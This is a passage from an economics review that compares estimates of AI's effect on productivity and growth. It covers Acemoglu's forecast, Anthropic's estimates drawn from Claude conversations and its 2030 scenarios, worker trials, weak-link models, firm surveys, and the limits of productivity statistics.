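### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

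*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses records of actual use instead of an experiment. Researchers had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude's help. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the tasks to occupations and wages. They assumed that there would be no gain in tasks that didn't appear in the sample, and that the whole economy would use AI for the tasks that did within ten years.

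Anthropic calculated an increase of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity growth. The comparable figure for TFP is 1.1 points, about sixteen times Acemoglu's. Anthropic does not offer the calculation as a forecast. Both it and Acemoglu hold AI's abilities fixed for ten years, so different assumptions about future models can't explain the gap.

More than half of the sixteenfold gap, measured in logs, comes from the profitable share. Acemoglu removes 77% of the exposed tasks as unprofitable, whereas Anthropic removes none of the tasks it observes. Without that step, Acemoglu's estimate would be 2.9%. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, overlooks this step and attributes the whole gap to the time savings because both approaches cover 18% to 20% of wages.

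Adhikari is right that the two also treat large savings differently. Acemoglu multiplies by the share of time saved, which is 0.80 for a task that AI makes five times as fast. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of the speedup, which is 1.61. The logarithm is correct if, when a task gets cheaper, people do enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same. In Acemoglu's model tasks are poor substitutes, so a task's share of spending would shrink as it got cheaper. The right number is then between 0.80 and 1.61, and is about 1.1 if the elasticity of substitution (how easily one task can replace another) is 0.5.

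The time savings are doubtful. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the transcripts don't show how long they spend checking or correcting the result. Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates with records from 1,000 software tasks. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the 0.50 for developers' estimates. But this tested estimates of how long a task takes, not of how much time AI saves.

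Anthropic's researchers soon lowered their own estimate. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the 1.8 points using a million conversations and a similar sample from business customers, whose software sends requests to Claude directly. They then multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, which reduced the gain to 1.2 points a year for ordinary conversations and 1.0 for business use. The correction may be too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time, when the attempt may have wasted some.

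They also allowed for weak links, which are tasks that improve slowly and limit total output because other tasks can't replace them. A teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still spends the same hours in the classroom. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks in a job and the correction for failures, the gain falls to 0.8 points for conversations and 0.6 for business use. By Anthropic's conversion, this is a TFP gain of roughly 4% to 5% over ten years, still at least five times Acemoglu's.

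The estimate depends more on how rare tasks are counted than on either correction. Appel and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. When they included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the result was about 5 points a year. The data don't show which threshold is right, since a few people using Claude for a task is little evidence that everyone in the occupation could.

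### Worker experiments up to 2026

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review by the economist Alex Imas, covers research up to March 2026 and reports mostly positive effects, from small gains to more than 50%.

There is now much better evidence on programming than the single web-server exercise. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three trials with nearly 5,000 developers and found that those with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). A smaller share of their code built successfully, so part of the gain may reflect lower-quality work. In an evaluation at Google, AI reduced the time per task by 21%. Both effects are far below the 56% from the web-server exercise, which supports Acemoglu's decision to leave that exercise out.

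Some trials found no benefit. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 tasks in code they knew well, and AI made them 19% slower. Afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on impressions of time saved. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on revenue or profit.

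Other trials suggest Acemoglu's figure is too low for some work. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI reduced radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44%, and screening detected 29% more cancers. Acemoglu's calculation would count the saved labour but not the better detection.

Together, these results make 27% a fair estimate of what the tools in the trials saved, and none of them supports a typical saving of 80%. They are much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026. Imas noted in March that agents such as Claude Code, which carry out long programming jobs with little help, were too new to appear in the numbers. Because it takes time to run and publish a trial after a model is released, forecasts based on trials will tend to lag behind the technology, as Tabarrok feared.

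It is also unclear how much of the time saved on a task becomes a saving for the firm. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. At workplaces that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out changes larger than 2%. They didn't measure output, so the workers may have got more done in the same hours. But if wages and hours stay the same, the employer gains only if workers use the saved time to produce something of value.

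## What later forecasts and productivity data show

Tabarrok gives no growth forecast of his own, but in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* he considers outcomes from a doubling of productivity growth to a singularity. Later forecasts vary almost as widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points. Twelve of the 14 are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. Some are for GDP and others for productivity, but that can't explain the gap between 3 and 18. The two high estimates come from models in which AI takes over all work within a few decades. Tabarrok's doubling would add about one point a year, which is within the range of the twelve lower estimates, but his singularity is closer to the two high ones.

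### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude, published it. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on an earlier version.

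Their model is a relative of Acemoglu's. Each task consists of many instances, such as single contract reviews. AI becomes useful for some tasks, firms use it for some instances of those tasks, and each of those instances becomes cheaper. For small changes, the result is again a multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of GDP × share of tasks affected × share of their instances done with AI × gain per instance

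Labour's share is 0.60. The gain is expressed as a logarithm, so the modest scenario's gain of 0.30 means costs fall by about 26%. Only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers, can be affected. For larger changes, the researchers solve the full model, which also includes investment, wages and the time displaced workers need to find new jobs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
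| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would be 3.8%. As in Acemoglu's paper, extra investment makes GDP rise by more than TFP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI. If investors responded only a third as strongly, the GDP gain would fall from 32% to 21%.

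The modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's estimate, in which the corresponding inputs are 20%, 23% and 27%. The main difference is that Acemoglu's 0.66% takes ten years, whereas the modest scenario reaches 0.7% within about six years of 2024, at nearly twice the annual rate. It does so even though it assumes that the gain per instance stops improving.

The researchers' starting values for the middle of 2026 already imply a noticeable effect. They put the share of tasks affected at 14% and the share of instances at 10%:

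0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.0025

On these numbers, AI had raised TFP by about 0.25% by mid-2026, more than a third of the gain Acemoglu expects over a decade. But the 14% comes from records of how people use Claude, and the 10% is a rough adjustment of surveys that ask whether firms use AI at all.

The extreme scenario is more surprising, because it reaches 15% growth even though the channels Tabarrok considers most important contribute almost nothing. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and improvements in tasks that machines already did before 2024. New tasks give people work but add nothing to output directly. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they omit some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up.

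The scenario therefore supports Tabarrok's objection to the inputs more than his objection to the missing channels. But the inputs for 2030 are assumptions, including the one that AI will do 60% of the work it could do by then. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

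### A model with feedback

GATE, a model published in 2025 by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, includes the feedback that the Anthropic model mostly omits. Investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output funds more computing power and research. Under the model's default settings, annual growth in world output reaches 30% by 2035. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

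GATE assumes that a single planner chooses how much to invest for the benefit of a typical household over its lifetime. Cunningham reports that this planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Anthropic puts annual US output at just over $30 trillion, so real investors spent far less than the planner would have. Erdil himself has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. GATE helps explain how Tabarrok's loop could work, but it is poor evidence that the loop will start within the decade Acemoglu's forecast covers.

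### Rapid progress without an explosion

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast.

They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. After ten years, their baseline growth of 4% to 5% a year would leave GDP 21% to 34% higher than growth of 2% would, whereas Acemoglu's largest estimate of the GDP gain is 1.56%.

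Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

The last condition may not be necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though research hardly speeds up. Sustaining such growth for many years might still require that condition.

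Moll and Imas have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario. But they would still win if growth reached 12%, so the bet is a weak test of their own figure of 4% to 5%.

### Weak links

The condition about spending matters because people don't buy unlimited amounts of whatever becomes cheap. As AI lowers the cost of some tasks, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks it can't improve, and these weak links increasingly determine total output.

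Suppose AI makes people and equipment A times as productive in tasks that account for 20% of costs, and both can move freely between tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the value in Anthropic's model, then:

output compared with before = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/√A)²

The table compares this with an elasticity of 1, where each task keeps the same share of spending, and with Acemoglu's method of multiplying the 20% by the cost saving.

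| Productivity in the affected tasks | Output gain, elasticity 0.5 | Output gain, elasticity 1 | Acemoglu's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 times | 34% | 58% | 18% |
| 100 times | 49% | 151% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 56% | Unlimited | 20% |

With weak links, even unlimited productivity in a fifth of the economy raises output by only 56%. This weakens predictions of explosive growth from progress in a few areas, such as programming or mathematics. But Acemoglu's method underestimates the gain from large improvements because it omits the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI has made cheap.

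Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used a model of this kind to study US growth since 1950. When a firm first switches a task from people to machines, the two cost about the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved faster by at least 5 percentage points a year.

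In this history, most past productivity growth came from better machines in tasks that machines already did, which supports Tabarrok's complaint about deepening of automation. But deepening alone wasn't enough. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

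In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth accelerates very slowly for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. The 4% leaves out some of AI's effect, because the constant-growth baseline already includes automation at its historical pace. They warn that the numbers are very preliminary and likely to change, since they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each sector had automated.

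Charles Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, whose extreme scenario includes weak links but still reaches 15% growth because it assumes that by 2030 AI will perform 30% of all the work people now do. Growth can therefore still be very fast despite weak links, depending on how quickly AI spreads to the tasks that are holding output back. Neither Tabarrok nor Acemoglu has good evidence about how quickly that will happen.

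### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In June 2026, two years after his paper, Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP by roughly 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He thought firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, adding 1% to 1.5% to GDP. His original estimates were 0.53% for TFP and 4.6% for tasks, so better models seem to have made little difference to his inputs.

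Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Acemoglu's claim follows from his formula, in which even huge savings add little if AI affects only 5% of tasks. He doubts that AGI is near, because he thinks current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect ideas that aren't obviously related.

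Acemoglu's point about ideas looks weaker after AI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His point about reading social situations is harder to dismiss, since solving a mathematical problem doesn't require knowing an office's history or what a client really wants. But AI doesn't have to be close to AGI to raise productivity by more than he estimated. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it in fewer than half of the instances of those tasks, and TFP rises by more than four times his 0.66%.

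Acemoglu also said that the real way for AI to complement people is to create new tasks, rather than help them do existing work faster. The creation of new tasks is one of the channels his 2024 estimate leaves out.

Acemoglu does not appear to have replied to Tabarrok directly, but he did have a public exchange with Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions that Acemoglu posted on Twitter and Gans's responses. Acemoglu worries that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", which is impressive but brittle and more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. Gans describes Acemoglu's remedy as keeping AI within safe domains, and objects that this would prevent the experiments that show people what AI is good for.

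Both arguments concern the share of tasks that AI can do profitably. If AI is brittle, firms have to pay people to check its work, and many uses won't be worth the cost. If governments confine AI to a few domains, the share will be small however capable it is. Acemoglu also wrote in the exchange that AI is potentially "very important and transformative", so his low estimate doesn't mean he expects it to remain unimportant.

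### What firms report

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI adoption was growing quickly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far. US productivity growth had risen in recent years, but the researchers attribute most of the rise to causes that came before generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. They published the paper in November 2026 but finished most of the analysis in June.

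Surveys of executives have found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and in late 2025, 18% of firms said they had.

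The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. If that figure refers to output per worker, dividing it by Acemoglu's multiplier of 1.75 gives a TFP gain of about 0.8%, more than he predicts over ten years. But expectations are weak evidence, especially from people who had seen almost no effect so far.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, also found that adoption was widespread but shallow among US firms. Executives reported larger gains than the researchers could measure. These seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs, which would help Tabarrok's case because Acemoglu's estimate counts only savings in labour costs.

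### What the productivity statistics can detect

Official figures for output per hour show no clear break from the long-run trend. US nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the full year was 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is very close to the average since 1947.

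Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8% and then cut it to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported. Even the average for the whole current business cycle changed in March 2026, when the Bureau raised it from 2.0% to 2.2% after new data and revisions. This 0.2-point increase is about three times the 0.064 points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI.

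TFP is harder still to measure, because statisticians must also estimate how much capital firms use. Recessions, energy prices and measurement errors all move it from year to year. Suppose these cause a typical variation (a standard deviation) of 1.5 percentage points, a round number chosen for illustration. An average over many years is more reliable than one year's figure, but its uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of years. If an effect has to be twice as large as the uncertainty to stand out, then:

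years needed ≈ (2 × 1.5 / extra growth per year)²

An extra 1 point of growth a year would take about nine years to detect, and an extra 0.064 points would take about 2,200. Both figures assume that growth without AI is known and constant, but it drifts. The American digital boom around 2000 changed the trend by more than twelve times the effect Acemoglu estimates, so even a much smaller shift could easily hide that effect.

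Anthropic's scenarios differ greatly in how easy they would be to detect. In the extreme one, TFP grows by 7.3% in the year to 2030 instead of 1%, which would show up in a single year's data. In the modest one, growth by then is only about 0.2 percentage points higher, which would take more than two centuries to detect at that rate. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027, so the unremarkable productivity figures of 2026 are still only weak evidence against any of them.

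Faster growth would not prove that AI caused it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends have been fairly consistent over time. If the gap widened after firms adopted AI, that would be better evidence of AI's effect than a national boom, though the exposed industries might have pulled ahead anyway.

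Soto and colleagues also explain why statisticians may mismeasure AI's contribution. Spending on data centres contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through early 2026, though imports of equipment partly offset this. If statisticians undercount the computers that firms have added, growth due to investment will look like TFP growth. They may also miss investments such as reorganising a business or training its staff. In services, they often infer output from revenue, so a law firm that uses AI to do the same work for half the price may appear to be producing less.
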